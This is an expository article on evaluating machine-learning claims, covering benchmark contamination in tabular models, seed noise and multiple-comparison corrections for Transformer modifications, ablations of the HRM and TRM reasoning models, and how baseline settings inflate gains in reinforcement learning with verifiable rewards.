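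Some models train on real tables, which contain patterns that a synthetic prior may miss. In *FlexTab*, Polewczyk, Schambach and colleagues (2026) trained one at the software company SAP on about 300,000 tables from public sources. Benchmarks draw on public sources too, so the team checked its collection for contamination. Even if some tables overlapped, the model did not top TabArena. On a version with one split per dataset, its average rank was 3.6, compared with 1.9 for TabPFN-2.6. It did lead on the CARTE collection, where the columns contain more meaningful text. The most direct way to check such a lead is to remove any test tables that also appear in the training data and rank the models again.

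Contamination is a greater concern for language models that receive a table as text. According to *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised many popular datasets word for word. Papers have nevertheless tested language models on those datasets. One evaluated its model on 169 datasets from Kaggle, including several versions of the Titanic passenger list, without discussing contamination. The effect of contamination seems to depend on recognisable column names or categories, so one simple test is to replace them with neutral labels and measure how far the score falls. A fall would not prove memorisation, since meaningful names can also help a model to reason about new data.

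### Outside tests

An outsider can now rerun one of these models cheaply. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) introduced TabICLv2, an open model, with a new generator of synthetic tables, a revised architecture and a different training procedure. An article in *Towards Data Science* on July 24, 2026 described a rerun on all 51 TabArena datasets, using the first official split of each. Machine Learning Times' *Tabular LLMs* (2026) reprints the article's opening, which contains the main figures. The rerun took 2.1 hours on one rented graphics processor and cost just over $2. It gave an Elo of 1559, against 1575 for the official results on the same splits. Sixteen of the 51 scores matched the official ones to four decimal places, and the largest difference was 3.5%.

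This is good evidence that the official scores are accurate. But the rerun used TabArena's datasets, splits and stored baseline scores, so it could not reveal flaws in any of them.

Polas (2026) made more independent choices in *Tabular Foundation Models vs Tuned Gradient Boosting for Telecom Churn*. The task was to predict which customers would leave a telephone company, using five public datasets, two of them fictional. Polas gave XGBoost and LightGBM 40 tuning trials each and CatBoost 25, and left the foundation models untuned. The main measure was the expected profit, under assumed costs, from offering a discount to the customers most likely to leave.

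TabPFN-3.5 earned significantly more than the best tuned trees on two of the five datasets, by 1.9% and 7.6%. On a third, it earned more in all ten splits, by 14.3% on average, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the study's 20 comparisons. The differences on the two fictional datasets were about 1% and not significant. The trees were not significantly better in any comparison. Increasing the search to 200 trials for LightGBM and CatBoost, on half of the splits of three datasets, did not change the conclusions. Even a statistically significant gain of 1.9% might not cover the cost of switching.

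Polas also re-examined an earlier study by Seyedzadeh and Karimi, which had concluded that foundation models decisively outperform trees at this task but had left XGBoost at its default settings. On the dataset where that study reported its largest gain, tuning XGBoost removed about a third of TabICLv2's lead.

A model can rank customers well and still give probabilities that are too high or too low. On one company's data, where 7.3% of customers left, TabICLv2 predicted about 5.2% on average. An operator who used those probabilities to decide whom to contact would have missed customers worth keeping and lost 15.7% of the attainable profit. Adjusting the probabilities using a separate set of customers reduced the loss to 6–8%. The best tuned trees lost 8.2% without adjustment, and TabPFN-3.5 lost 5.5%.

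## Telling a gain from random variation

The telephone-company study in the previous section adjusted for making 20 comparisons, because with that many, at least one difference will probably look real by chance. The random seed also affects the result of each comparison. Repeating a run with a different seed costs almost nothing on a small table, but training a language model once can cost thousands of dollars, so researchers who modify the Transformer often train each version only once.

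### Measuring the noise floor

Scores can vary more between random seeds than sampling error in the test set would explain. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the scores of fine-tuned models that differed only in their seeds varied about twice as much as the sampling error expected with 1,000 test questions.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, measured the noise floor of a Transformer with 1.2 billion parameters by training it with three seeds. Its average accuracy over 12 tasks was 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between one run and the average:

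s = √( Σ(x_i − x̄)² / (n − 1) )

Here x̄ is the average of the n scores, 48.29. The three runs differ from it by −0.09, −0.14 and +0.24, so s is about 0.21 points.

*Signal and Noise* (2025) separately measures the noise from the initial weights and from the data order. Scores also fluctuate between the copies of a model saved late in training, so the paper averages the last few copies of each run before computing the spread between runs. When repeated runs would take too much compute, it uses the fluctuation between those copies in place of that spread. Zhao and colleagues write in their main text that their seeds changed both the initial weights and the data order, but in an appendix they write that the data order stayed fixed. If the appendix is right, the figure of 0.21 leaves out one source of noise and is probably too low.

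Another shortcut is to repeat only the end of training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last tenth of one run on three different sets of data and got average scores of 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6. The three models shared the first nine-tenths of their training, so fully separate runs would probably vary more.

A noise floor applies only to the score and kind of training it was measured on. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, warns that random choices alone can move benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 points in models of about this size trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Averages over many tasks are steadier. When Zhao and colleagues retrained their baseline on different hardware, the 12-task average changed by 0.01 points, but one task rose by 2.9 points and another fell by 2.1. If a paper highlights its two best tasks,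 those gains may be only random variation.

### Comparing averages over seeds

An average of several runs is more reliable than a single run. Its standard error, s/√n, is the typical distance between that average and the one that endless runs would give. A t-test divides the gap between two averages by the standard error of the gap. Welch's version allows the two methods to have different amounts of noise:

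t = (x̄_A − x̄_B) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)

The test converts t into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the methods were equally good. The conversion depends on the number of runs, because a few runs give only a rough estimate of s.

*ReScraper* (2026) gives a clear example of a gain larger than random variation, although it compares two ways of cleaning training text rather than two architectures. A model with 400 million parameters, trained five times on each version of the text, averaged 0.1539 with the new method and 0.1416 with the old one. The standard deviations were 0.0039 and 0.0036, so t is about 5.2 and p is below 0.001. Every run with the new method also beat every run with the old one, which would have a 1 in 252 chance of happening if the methods were equal.

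Researchers can sometimes remove some of the noise from a comparison by running both methods with the same seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a model with 3 billion parameters benefits from a short warm-up on artificial data. Across three seeds, the baseline scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and the gains with the same seeds were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7. The gains varied less than the baseline scores because seeds that raised one version's score tended to raise the other's.

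### Transformer modifications in 2021

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, investigated why so few proposed changes to the Transformer had caught on. They rebuilt dozens of them in one codebase at Google, kept the settings almost the same throughout, and used a baseline with 223 million parameters. To measure random variation, they trained each version five times for an eighth of the full length. The baseline's loss, a measure of prediction error on unseen text, was 2.182 with a standard deviation of 0.005.

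Most modifications brought no real improvement. Most of those that helped were small changes, made the model larger or slower, or came from the codebase the team was using. Faulty reimplementation is unlikely to explain the failures, since the inventors of six modifications checked the code and all approved it. One small change, an activation function called SwiGLU, cut the loss to 2.127, an improvement of about 11 standard deviations. SwiGLU has since become standard, and Zhao and colleagues include it in their baseline, so new modifications have to improve on a design that already includes some of the old ones.

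Narang and colleagues measured random variation only in the loss. A model with an alternative activation function finished with exactly the same loss as the baseline but scored 75.8 on a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with the baseline's 71.7. Without repeated full runs, we can't tell whether that four-point difference was due to chance.

### Nineteen modifications in 2026

Zhao and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent repeated the exercise in May 2026 with larger models and newer modifications. The paper refers to 20 modifications, but its results table lists 19 and the baseline. Each model trained on the same 23 billion tokens, with the same learning rate and nearly identical computation. The 12 tasks cover areas such as school science, reading comprehension and common sense. The team chose the modifications to cover the main parts of a Transformer, so they are not a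 random sample of published ideas.

At 1.2 billion parameters, only the baseline, Softpick and QK-Norm had three runs. The paper calculates a z-score for each method by subtracting the baseline's average from one of the method's scores and dividing by 0.208, the baseline's standard deviation. Of the 19 modifications, six were more than two standard deviations better than the baseline, six were more than two worse, and seven fell in between. The table lists nine of the 19, with changes in percentage points from the baseline's scores of 48.29% at 1.2 billion parameters and 49.89% at 3 billion.

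| Modification | What it changes | Change at 1.2 billion | Paper's corrected p-value | Change at 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets low attention weights to zero | +0.93 | 0.00015 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | Moves one of the steps that rescale signals | +0.67 | 0.027 | Training failed |
| QK-Norm | Rescales the vectors that attention compares | +0.53 | 0.23 | +1.39 |
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | Adds a different activation function to QK-Norm | +0.34 | 1.00 | +1.69 |
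| LayerScale | Starts each layer with a tiny contribution | −0.91 | 0.00018 | Not trained |
| HyperConnections | Adds a slower channel between layers | −2.03 | Below 0.0001 | Training failed |
| AttnRes | Mixes the outputs of earlier layers | −6.11 | Below 0.0001 | −6.67 |
| SSMax | Adjusts how sharply attention focuses | −6.21 | Below 0.0001 | Training failed |
| Sigmoid attention | Weights each token independently | −16.12 | Below 0.0001 | −18.03 |

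The p-values need correcting because running more tests makes a false alarm more likely. At the usual 5% threshold, a test of a modification that does nothing has a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm. With 19 independent tests of such modifications, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^19, or 62%. The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the number of tests, up to a maximum of 1, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. By the paper's figures, two gains remain significant after this correction, Softpick's and HybridNorm's.

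### How strong is the evidence for Softpick?

Softpick's z-score is (49.22 − 48.29)/0.208, or about 4.5. On a normal curve, that gives a p-value of about 0.000008, or 0.00015 after multiplying by 19. This calculation treats 0.208 as the exact standard deviation of the noise, but the three runs are compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.3 points. If it were 0.6, a lead of 0.93 points would be unremarkable.

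A t-test allows for this uncertainty. Comparing one run of a new method with the average of three baseline runs also requires dividing the z-score by √(1 + 1/3), because the baseline's average is uncertain too. This gives p-values of about 0.06 for Softpick and 0.11 for HybridNorm, before correction for the 19 tests. To pass the corrected test, a method with a single run would need to beat the baseline by about 4.7 points. The three largest failures (sigmoid attention, SSMax and AttnRes) differ from the baseline by enough to pass it.

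Softpick's other two runs strengthen its case. Its three scores were 49.22%, 49.05% and 49.31%, with an average of 49.19% and a standard deviation of 0.13. Welch's test gives

t = (49.19 − 48.29) / √(0.21²/3 + 0.13²/3) ≈ 6.4,

and p = 0.0053, as the paper reports. This t is higher than the one in the text-cleaning example, but the p-value is weaker because there were three runs of each method instead of five. Zhao and colleagues say that the number of methods tested does not inflate this result. But they repeated Softpick because it was one of the strongest of the 19, so the correction should still apply. It raises the p-value to about 0.10, above the usual threshold.

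Even so, the gain may well be real, since every Softpick run beat every baseline run. If we assume all methods are equally noisy and estimate the noise from the baseline, Softpick and QK-Norm runs together, the corrected p-value falls to about 0.01. The gain seems probable, but the paper's figure of 0.00015 greatly overstates the evidence.

Fresh runs help here, as they do after tuning. If a team picks the best few candidates from single runs and then judges them only on new seeds, it needs to correct for multiple comparisons only among those few.

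There is a further complication, because the function that Zhao and colleagues tested is not the published Softpick. A Transformer normally turns relevance scores into attention weights with a function called softmax, which makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. Zhao and colleagues compute those weights, subtract 1/n from each, where n is the number of tokens, and set negative results to zero. The inventors, Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, defined it differently, as

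max(e^x_i − 1, 0) / Σ|e^x_j − 1|,

where x_i is the relevance score of token i. Their version roughly matched softmax at 340 million parameters. At 1.8 billion, with the settings unchanged, it was worse on every task they tried. The 2026 result therefore supports a related function that deserves its own replication.

### What happened at 3 billion parameters

Ten of the 13 configurations that Zhao and colleagues tried at 3 billion parameters finished training. HybridNorm, one of the two methods that passed the paper's corrected test, failed with all three seeds within the first 3,500 of 44,000 steps. Three failures at nearly the same point are good evidence that the method is unstable at this size with this training recipe. A lower learning rate might have prevented them.

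Seven modifications that had beaten the baseline at the smaller size finished training at the larger size, and all seven beat it again, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. All seven were compared with the same baseline run, so if that run scored low by chance, every gain is too large by the same amount. In the warm-up study, the baseline's standard deviation at this size was about 0.25 points. If the noise here was similar, chance could explain part of the gains but probably not all of them.

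The title's claim that most modifications "still do not transfer" is therefore too strong. A study that can detect only large effects cannot rule out smaller ones. QK-Norm + GeGLU had no detectable effect at 1.2 billion parameters but the largest gain at 3 billion.

### Why a good loss can hide a bad model

Sigmoid attention finished training with a loss of 2.547, only 0.058 above the baseline's 2.489, yet it scored 16 points lower on the 12 tasks. The loss is the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave the correct next token. Grammar and nearby words are enough to predict many tokens, and a damaged model can still do well on those. If 2% of tokens require the model to find a particular word much earlier in the text, and the probability it gives those tokens falls to a twentieth of what it was, the average loss rises by 0.02 × log 20, or 0.06. This is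 about the gap that Zhao and colleagues observed.

One of their tasks, LAMBADA, tests this ability directly by requiring the model to supply the last word of a passage, which usually depends on something much earlier. Accuracy fell from 42% to almost zero. Zhao and colleagues suggest that attention without softmax becomes too diffuse to pick out a single word.

Their formula probably made this worse. It divides every attention weight by n, so in a text of 1,024 tokens no token can have a weight above 1/1,024. With softmax, one token can receive nearly all the weight. To partly compensate, the network would have to learn to enlarge the signals it passes on. Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, subtract log n from each relevance score instead. This makes the weights small at the start of training but lets any of them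 rise towards 1. In a model with a billion parameters, their version scored 59.7% on LAMBADA, against 58.4% for softmax. It also encoded word positions differently, so the formula may not explain the whole gain.

The paper's account of the 16-point drop in the average is also incomplete. It reports that the other 11 tasks each lost 3 to 8 points, but those losses and the collapse on LAMBADA would together lower the average by at most 11 points.

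The same kind of gap appeared in the 2021 study. A modification called transparent attention finished with a loss 2% above the baseline's but scored 54.3 instead of 71.7 on the language-understanding tasks. Loss was still a useful guide overall. Across all the modifications Narang and colleagues tested, its rank correlation with task performance ranged from 0.69 to 0.87. In 2026, too, sigmoid attention's higher loss correctly indicated that it was worse than the baseline, since the difference was about four times that between the two baseline runs on different hardware. But the loss did not indicate how much worse, because AttnRes had a far higher loss than sigmoid attention, 2.817, and still scored ten points more.

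An average over tasks can hide a weakness in the same way. Allen-Zhu (2026), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, trained models that replace attention with a running memory that needs less compute. Some matched or beat Transformers in average score across 13 benchmarks but could not reliably recall a birth year from a text of about 500 tokens.

### Was one recipe fair to every method?

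The main objection to the 2026 study is that Zhao and colleagues did not tune each modification separately. They used one standard recipe for everything because they thought separate tuning would bring back the differences in effort they wanted to remove. But giving every method the same amount of tuning would also remove those differences. A shared recipe is neutral only if it suits every method equally well, but this one resembles the baseline's usual settings. *Explicit Multi-head Attention for Inter-head Interaction in Large Language Models* (2026) found that versions of the Transformer differ in their sensitivity to the learning rate even at the same size.

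Narang and colleagues answered a similar objection in 2021. They argued that a useful modification should work without much tuning, and that if settings were the problem, at least a few modifications should have happened to suit the ones used. They also tried 25 configurations of one method, the Universal Transformer. The best lowered its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the baseline's 2.182. This shows that tuning does not always bring a method level with the baseline, but it is only one case, and the improvement from tuning was far larger than the noise. The argument that some modifications should have suited the settings by chance is also weak, because those settings came from an earlier model much like the baseline.

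When a shared recipe favours the baseline, a gain is more convincing, but a failure is weaker evidence against the new method. LayerScale's inventors, for example, had adjusted their other settings to suit its tiny starting values. The HyperConnections result is even weaker evidence about the published method, because Zhao and colleagues built only a simplified version of it.

A fairer study would be affordable for many laboratories. One run at 1.2 billion parameters took eight processors about 16 hours, or 128 processor-hours. Allen-Zhu's figures for the 2026 experiments imply a price of about $2.50 per processor-hour, though Zhao and colleagues do not name their hardware. A team could try five learning rates for the baseline and each of the 19 modifications, in runs a tenth of the full length, and then train each at its best rate with five new seeds. This would take the equivalent of 110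 full runs and cost about $35,000, compared with about $8,000 for the original 26 runs. If the noise stayed near 0.21 points, a gain of about 0.6 points could pass the corrected test with five runs of each method, compared with about 1.1 points with three. Training the baseline and the five best modifications with five seeds each at 3 billion parameters would add about $86,000.

Tuning could rescue HybridNorm at the larger size and improve some of the failures, especially if the team also used each inventor's recommended settings. It could also shrink Softpick's lead, since the baseline would get the same tuning. The study would still miss any advantage that appears only with longer training. Canon layers, invented by Allen-Zhu, mix each token's signal with those of the three tokens before it. Noise mostly hid their benefit at 100 billion tokens. Allen-Zhu's 2026 experiments tuned the learning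 rate of every model and trained on at least a trillion tokens. The worst Transformer with Canon layers beat the best one without them in all four settings, and at the best learning rates the gains were 0.8 to 1.5 points. Extending one of the 1.2-billion-parameter runs to a trillion tokens would raise its cost from about $320 to $14,000.

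## Finding which component produces the gain

Even a gain that clearly exceeds random variation may not come from the new architecture. Two kinds of ablation can help find the source of the gain. A swap puts an older architecture into the new system and changes nothing else. If the score barely falls, the rest of the system produced most of the gain. A removal retrains the system without one component and measures how far the score falls.

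The retraining matters because a trained network comes to depend on all its parts. Switching one off after training usually lowers its performance, even if a network trained without that part would have done just as well.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, published a network with only 27 million parameters that seemed to reason better than much larger language models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, reported that the network, called HRM, scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, and the solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. The researchers attributed HRM's performance to its brain-inspired design.

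HRM contains two modules, each a four-layer Transformer with its own running state. The low-level module, meant for detailed work, updates its state z_L at every step. The high-level module, meant for planning, updates its state z_H once every T steps:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x), at every step

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L), after every T steps

Here x is the puzzle. With T = 2 and two such cycles, one pass has four low-level updates and two high-level ones, and the model then computes its answer from z_H.

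An outer loop runs the two modules repeatedly. Each pass produces a complete answer, and the model can start another pass from the states it has reached, up to 16 times. Training adjusts the parameters after every pass, and a learned halting rule determines when to move on to a new puzzle.

HRM also relies heavily on data augmentation. Wang and colleagues made altered copies of each task by moving, rotating and flipping the grids and swapping colours. At test time the model answered 1,000 versions of each puzzle. They then undid the alterations in its answers and used the two most common results as its two attempts.

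Their own baseline, a Transformer of the same size, scored 21%. But they attribute the improvement to substituting HRM's architecture and adding the halting rule, so the comparison changed at least two things at once.

### What ARC Prize found

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested HRM on 100 hidden tasks. Its report, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, gives a score of 32%, compared with a claimed 41% on the 400 public tasks. ARC Prize said some drop was normal because nobody had checked that the two sets were equally hard, though this one was on the high side. It expected a badly overfitted model to score 10% or less. Even if the sets were equally hard, the choice of tasks would give the difference a standard error of about 5 points, so a 9-point drop is compatible with the claim. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2%.

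ARC Prize then replaced the model in HRM's pipeline with a Transformer of equal size. Without any tuning, the Transformer came within about 5 points of HRM. The number of passes mattered far more. A second pass, which let HRM refine its first answer once, raised its score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled the score.

Together, the two experiments show whether the loop needed HRM's architecture. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, quotes the figures from ARC Prize's analysis:

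| Architecture | One pass | Repeated passes |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | 19% | 39.0% |
| Transformer of equal size | About the same | 35.7% |

The loop added about 20 points to HRM and about 17 to the Transformer, so only about 3 points of HRM's gain from the loop depended on its modules.

The loop helped mainly during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes but run with only one at test time scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with a single pass. Learning to improve on its earlier answers apparently made the model's first answer better too.

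ARC Prize also changed the training data. HRM had originally trained on 960 tasks, including the demonstration pairs (but not the test answers) of the 400 tasks used to evaluate it. When ARC Prize trained it only on the demonstration pairs from those 400 tasks, it still reached 31%. Most of the score therefore came from learning each test puzzle's rule from altered copies of its own examples. The rules allow this, but it makes the result weaker evidence of general reasoning. Training with 300 altered copies per task worked almost as well as training with 1,000.

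When HRM solves a test grid, it receives only the grid and a label for the puzzle, not the puzzle's demonstrations. It has to learn what each label stands for during training, so it cannot attempt a puzzle that was absent from training. The HRM team told ARC Prize that it had tried showing the model the demonstrations instead of labels. The team said this worked well on larger datasets of similar puzzles, but labels did significantly better on ARC's small dataset. ARC Prize did not check this, and its account includes no reply from the team about the hierarchy.

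### Matching parameters, computation and training steps

The Transformer in ARC Prize's swap had as many parameters as HRM but did less computation. HRM runs its layers several times in each pass:

2 cycles × (2 low-level updates × 4 layers + 1 high-level update × 4 layers) = 24 layer runs.

An ordinary eight-layer Transformer has about the same number of parameters and runs each layer once. There are two obvious ways to bring its computation up to HRM's level, and each changes something else:

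| Model | Parameters | Layer runs per pass |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 24 |
| 8-layer Transformer | 27 million | 8 |
| 24-layer Transformer | About 80 million | 24 |
| 8-layer Transformer, run three times | 27 million | 24 |

The 24-layer Transformer has three times as many parameters as HRM, which may help it or may lead it to memorise a small training set. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) varied the number of different layers on ARC tasks while keeping that number times the number of repeats constant. Models with too many different layers overfitted, and models with too few lacked capacity. Running eight layers three times matches HRM in both parameters and layers applied per pass, but it makes the baseline recurrent within each pass too. This baseline can therefore test whether two levels are better than one, but not whether the extra repetition helps.

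Even with equal layer runs, the two models would need different amounts of computation to train. Training also sends an error signal backwards through the network, which takes roughly twice as much computation per layer as running it forwards. HRM sends this signal back through only the last update of each module, or eight layers in total. Ignoring the halting rule, an HRM training step therefore takes (24 + 2 × 8) / (8 + 2 × 8), or about 1.7, times as much computation as one for the eight-layer Transformer, although answering a puzzle takes three times as much.

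Researchers must also choose whether to match models on training steps or training time. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed HRM's high-level module and gave the low-level one eight layers. After the same number of steps, this simpler model did about as well as HRM on Sudoku, or slightly better. It finished training in 1 hour 48 minutes, while HRM took 4 hours 21 minutes, so matching training time would have given the simpler model 2.4 times as many steps.

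HRM's remaining lead after ARC Prize's swap could therefore come from the hierarchy, the extra computation, or settings that Sapient had chosen for HRM and nobody had adjusted for the Transformer. The extra computation and the settings both favour HRM, so the hierarchy probably contributed less than 5 points on this benchmark, and perhaps nothing.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, kept HRM's loop and its two states but replaced both modules with a single two-layer network. The resulting Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has 5 to 7 million parameters. It scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1. After training on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles, it solved 87.4% of a set of very hard ones, compared with HRM's 55.0%.

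To explain the gain on Sudoku, Jolicoeur-Martineau put HRM's choices back into TRM one at a time:

| Change to TRM | Sudokus solved | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Send the error signal through only the last two updates | 56.5% | 30.9 |
| Make fewer updates per pass | 73.7% | 13.7 |
| Use attention instead of an MLP to combine cells | 74.7% | 12.7 |
| Use four layers and half as many low-level updates | 79.5% | 7.9 |
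| Stop averaging the parameters over training | 79.9% | 7.5 |
| Use two separate networks | 82.4% | 5.0 |
| Use HRM's halting rule | 86.1% | 1.3 |

The losses in the last column add up to 79 points, but TRM's whole lead over HRM was only 32.4, so they can't be read as each component's share of the improvement. Some of the components must depend on each other. If a method works only when A and B are both present, removing either one eliminates the entire gain, and the two losses add up to twice the gain. Conversely, if A and B do the same job, removing just one doesn't lower the score, which could wrongly suggest that neither matters.

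Testing every combination would show which component produces the gain, but seven choices with two options each make 128 combinations. A Sudoku run took up to about 36 hours on one graphics processor, so the full set could need about 4,600 hours, even with only one seed per combination. Testing only combinations of the two or three components that matter most takes less computing time.

TRM solved 87.4% of the Sudokus with 42 layer runs per pass, while HRM solved 61.6% with 48, so more layer runs do not explain TRM's lead. But TRM sent its error signal back through more updates, and the ablation suggests this was the most important change.

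### Was the hierarchy useful after all?

Using two separate networks made TRM worse, which counts against HRM's hierarchy. But when Jolicoeur-Martineau merged the two states into one, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 71.9%, so some part of the two-level design seemed useful.

*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, November 2026) suggests which part. It describes a model with a single state whose components change at different speeds. The fastest components are replaced completely at every update, while the slowest move only 1/49 of the way towards their new value. The model reads its answer from the slower half. With the same data, number of parameters and computation as TRM, it solved 92.1% of the hard Sudokus at its best point in training, compared with 88.3% for a carefully tuned TRM. At the end of training the figures were 91.2% and 77.3%, but each is an average of only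 two runs, and TRM's two runs differed by almost 15 points.

Without the gradual updates, the single-state model solved over 99% of its training puzzles but only 55.0% of the test puzzles. So a slowly changing state seems to help, as HRM's inventors believed. But it appears to help by preventing memorisation, and it doesn't need a second module or a second state.

*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) compares one shared module with two separate ones at equal parameter counts. The shared module did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, the separate ones did slightly better on two other tasks, and there was almost no difference on arithmetic puzzles. The training procedure mattered much more. Eight runs on the arithmetic puzzles used the same architecture and forward computation and differed only in how far back the error signal travelled. Their accuracy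 on answers outside the training range varied from 8% to 71%. Each setting was run only once, but random variation between runs is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

These ablations are more trustworthy than the paper's main comparison with HRM and TRM. Several baseline scores in that comparison are supposed to come from retraining but exactly match the originally published scores, even on Sudoku, where the training data was different.

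The evidence for the outer loop is much stronger than the evidence for the hierarchy. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) trained Transformers of about HRM's size on the hard Sudokus. Two models that refined a single state over 16 steps solved 51.4% and 48.4% of the puzzles, while one that made a single pass solved at most 0.4%. They used the test puzzles to choose the best saved copy of each model, and other copies of the first recurrent model solved only 25% to 34%. The result is therefore weak evidence that the recurrent models equal HRM. It is still strong evidence that recurrence matters, because even the lower scores are far above the single-pass model's.

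They also switched off parts of the released HRM without retraining it. Erasing the high-level state at every step lowered the share of correct Sudoku cells by 19 points. This is compatible with the good results of retrained models that lacked such a state, because a trained HRM can rely on something that a different network would not need. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on a trained TRM. Replacing the puzzle labels with a blank reduced its accuracy from 40% to zero, which shows how much that model depends on labels but not how well a model trained without them would do. A single attempt at each unaltered puzzle scored 29.25%, so about a quarter of the 40% came from combining 1,000 answers by voting.

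Other work improved these models without changing their architecture. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, noticed that HRM sometimes failed on Sudokus with only one empty cell. Adding easier puzzles to its training raised its accuracy on the hard ones from 54.5% to 59.9%. When they also ran several saved copies of the model on several equivalent versions of each puzzle, accuracy reached 96.9%, well above TRM's published score. The architecture can clearly do better than 54.5%, but this result doesn't prove that HRM is the better design, because it took much more computation than one HRM run.

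In the maze task, correcting a mistake in the training data raised TRM's score without any change to its architecture. The model has to find the shortest path, but many mazes have several equally short ones, and a fixed rule determines which is the correct answer. TRM's code augmented the training data by rotating and reflecting each maze along with its path. The resulting path often broke the rule, so the model was trained on wrong answers. When Glass and colleagues trained TRM on this data, it solved only 11.7% of the test mazes, compared with 84.6% without augmentation. When they recomputed the paths for the transformed mazes, it solved 94.5%. Correct augmentation therefore added about 10 points, almost as much as TRM's published lead over HRM on mazes (85.3% to 74.5%), and HRM had used no augmentation on that task.

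### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

Researchers can also add the new component to the baseline. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network, or KAN, replaces each of an MLP's connection weights with a learnable curve. *KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) compared the two with equal numbers of parameters and with equal numbers of arithmetic operations. MLPs generally did better on images, text, audio and ordinary machine-learning datasets, while KANs did better at fitting mathematical formulas. When Yu and colleagues replaced an MLP's usual nonlinear function with the same kind of learnable curve, the MLP matched or beat the KAN on formulas too, which showed that the KAN's advantage came from the curves and not from the rest of its design.

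Later work showed that models with equal operation counts can differ greatly in speed. *FlashKAT* (Raffel and Chen, 2025) examined a Transformer that used a more efficient kind of KAN layer. This model needed about as many operations as an ordinary Transformer but took over 100 times as long to train, mainly because the processor kept waiting for data from memory. Rewriting the code removed most of the delay, so the slowness came largely from the implementation.

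### When the architecture deserves the credit

An ablation can give an architecture too little credit if the component that produced the gain works only with that architecture. Adding the component to the baseline tests for this. When ARC Prize added the outer loop to an ordinary Transformer, the Transformer got most of the benefit, so HRM's modules deserve little credit for it. If the Transformer had gained only 2 points from the loop, the modules would have deserved most of the credit, even though removing the loop from HRM would still have seemed to show that the loop produced the gain.

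Some components cannot be added to the baseline without changing what it is. A Transformer that repeatedly refines its own state is already a recurrent architecture, so the gap between 0.4% and about 50% on Sudoku is a success for recurrence. But HRM did not introduce that idea. ARC Prize points out that the 2018 Universal Transformer already had a refinement loop and a form of learned halting.

TRM's small network may have helped for a similar reason, by making a better training procedure easier to use. TRM's largest gain came from sending the error signal through a whole cycle of updates, which requires storing the results of every layer along the way. Even with two layers, the longest cycles that Jolicoeur-Martineau tried needed more memory than was available. A four-layer network would have reached that limit with shorter cycles.

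An architecture can also be better because it trains faster. An LSTM has to process a text one word at a time, while a Transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, so it can learn from far more text in a day. A comparison would capture this advantage if both models trained for the same time on the same hardware, but not if they trained on the same amount of text.

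## Checking the starting score in language-model training claims

In many studies of language models, researchers train a released model further and report how much its score rose. The baseline is the same model before the extra training. It needs no hyperparameter search, but its score still depends on how researchers pose the questions and read the answers. Poor choices can lower that score as much as poor tuning lowers the score of boosted trees.

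### Training on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses questions whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics. The model writes several solutions to each question, say eight. The program finds the final answer in each solution and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In GRPO, a common version of the method, solution i then gets the advantage

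A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s,

where r_i is its reward, and r̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of the eight rewards. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. If two of the eight are right, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from that question.

At least four settings can lower the score before training. The prompt may suit the model badly, especially a base model, which has only learned to continue text. The grading program may accept only answers inside a typeset box, so it marks correct answers elsewhere as wrong. The temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less probable next token, may be wrong for that model. The output limit may cut off a solution before it reaches an answer. Training adapts the model to these settings,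 because a solution without a box or a final answer earns no reward. The settings therefore lower the score less after training, and the resulting gain looks like better reasoning.

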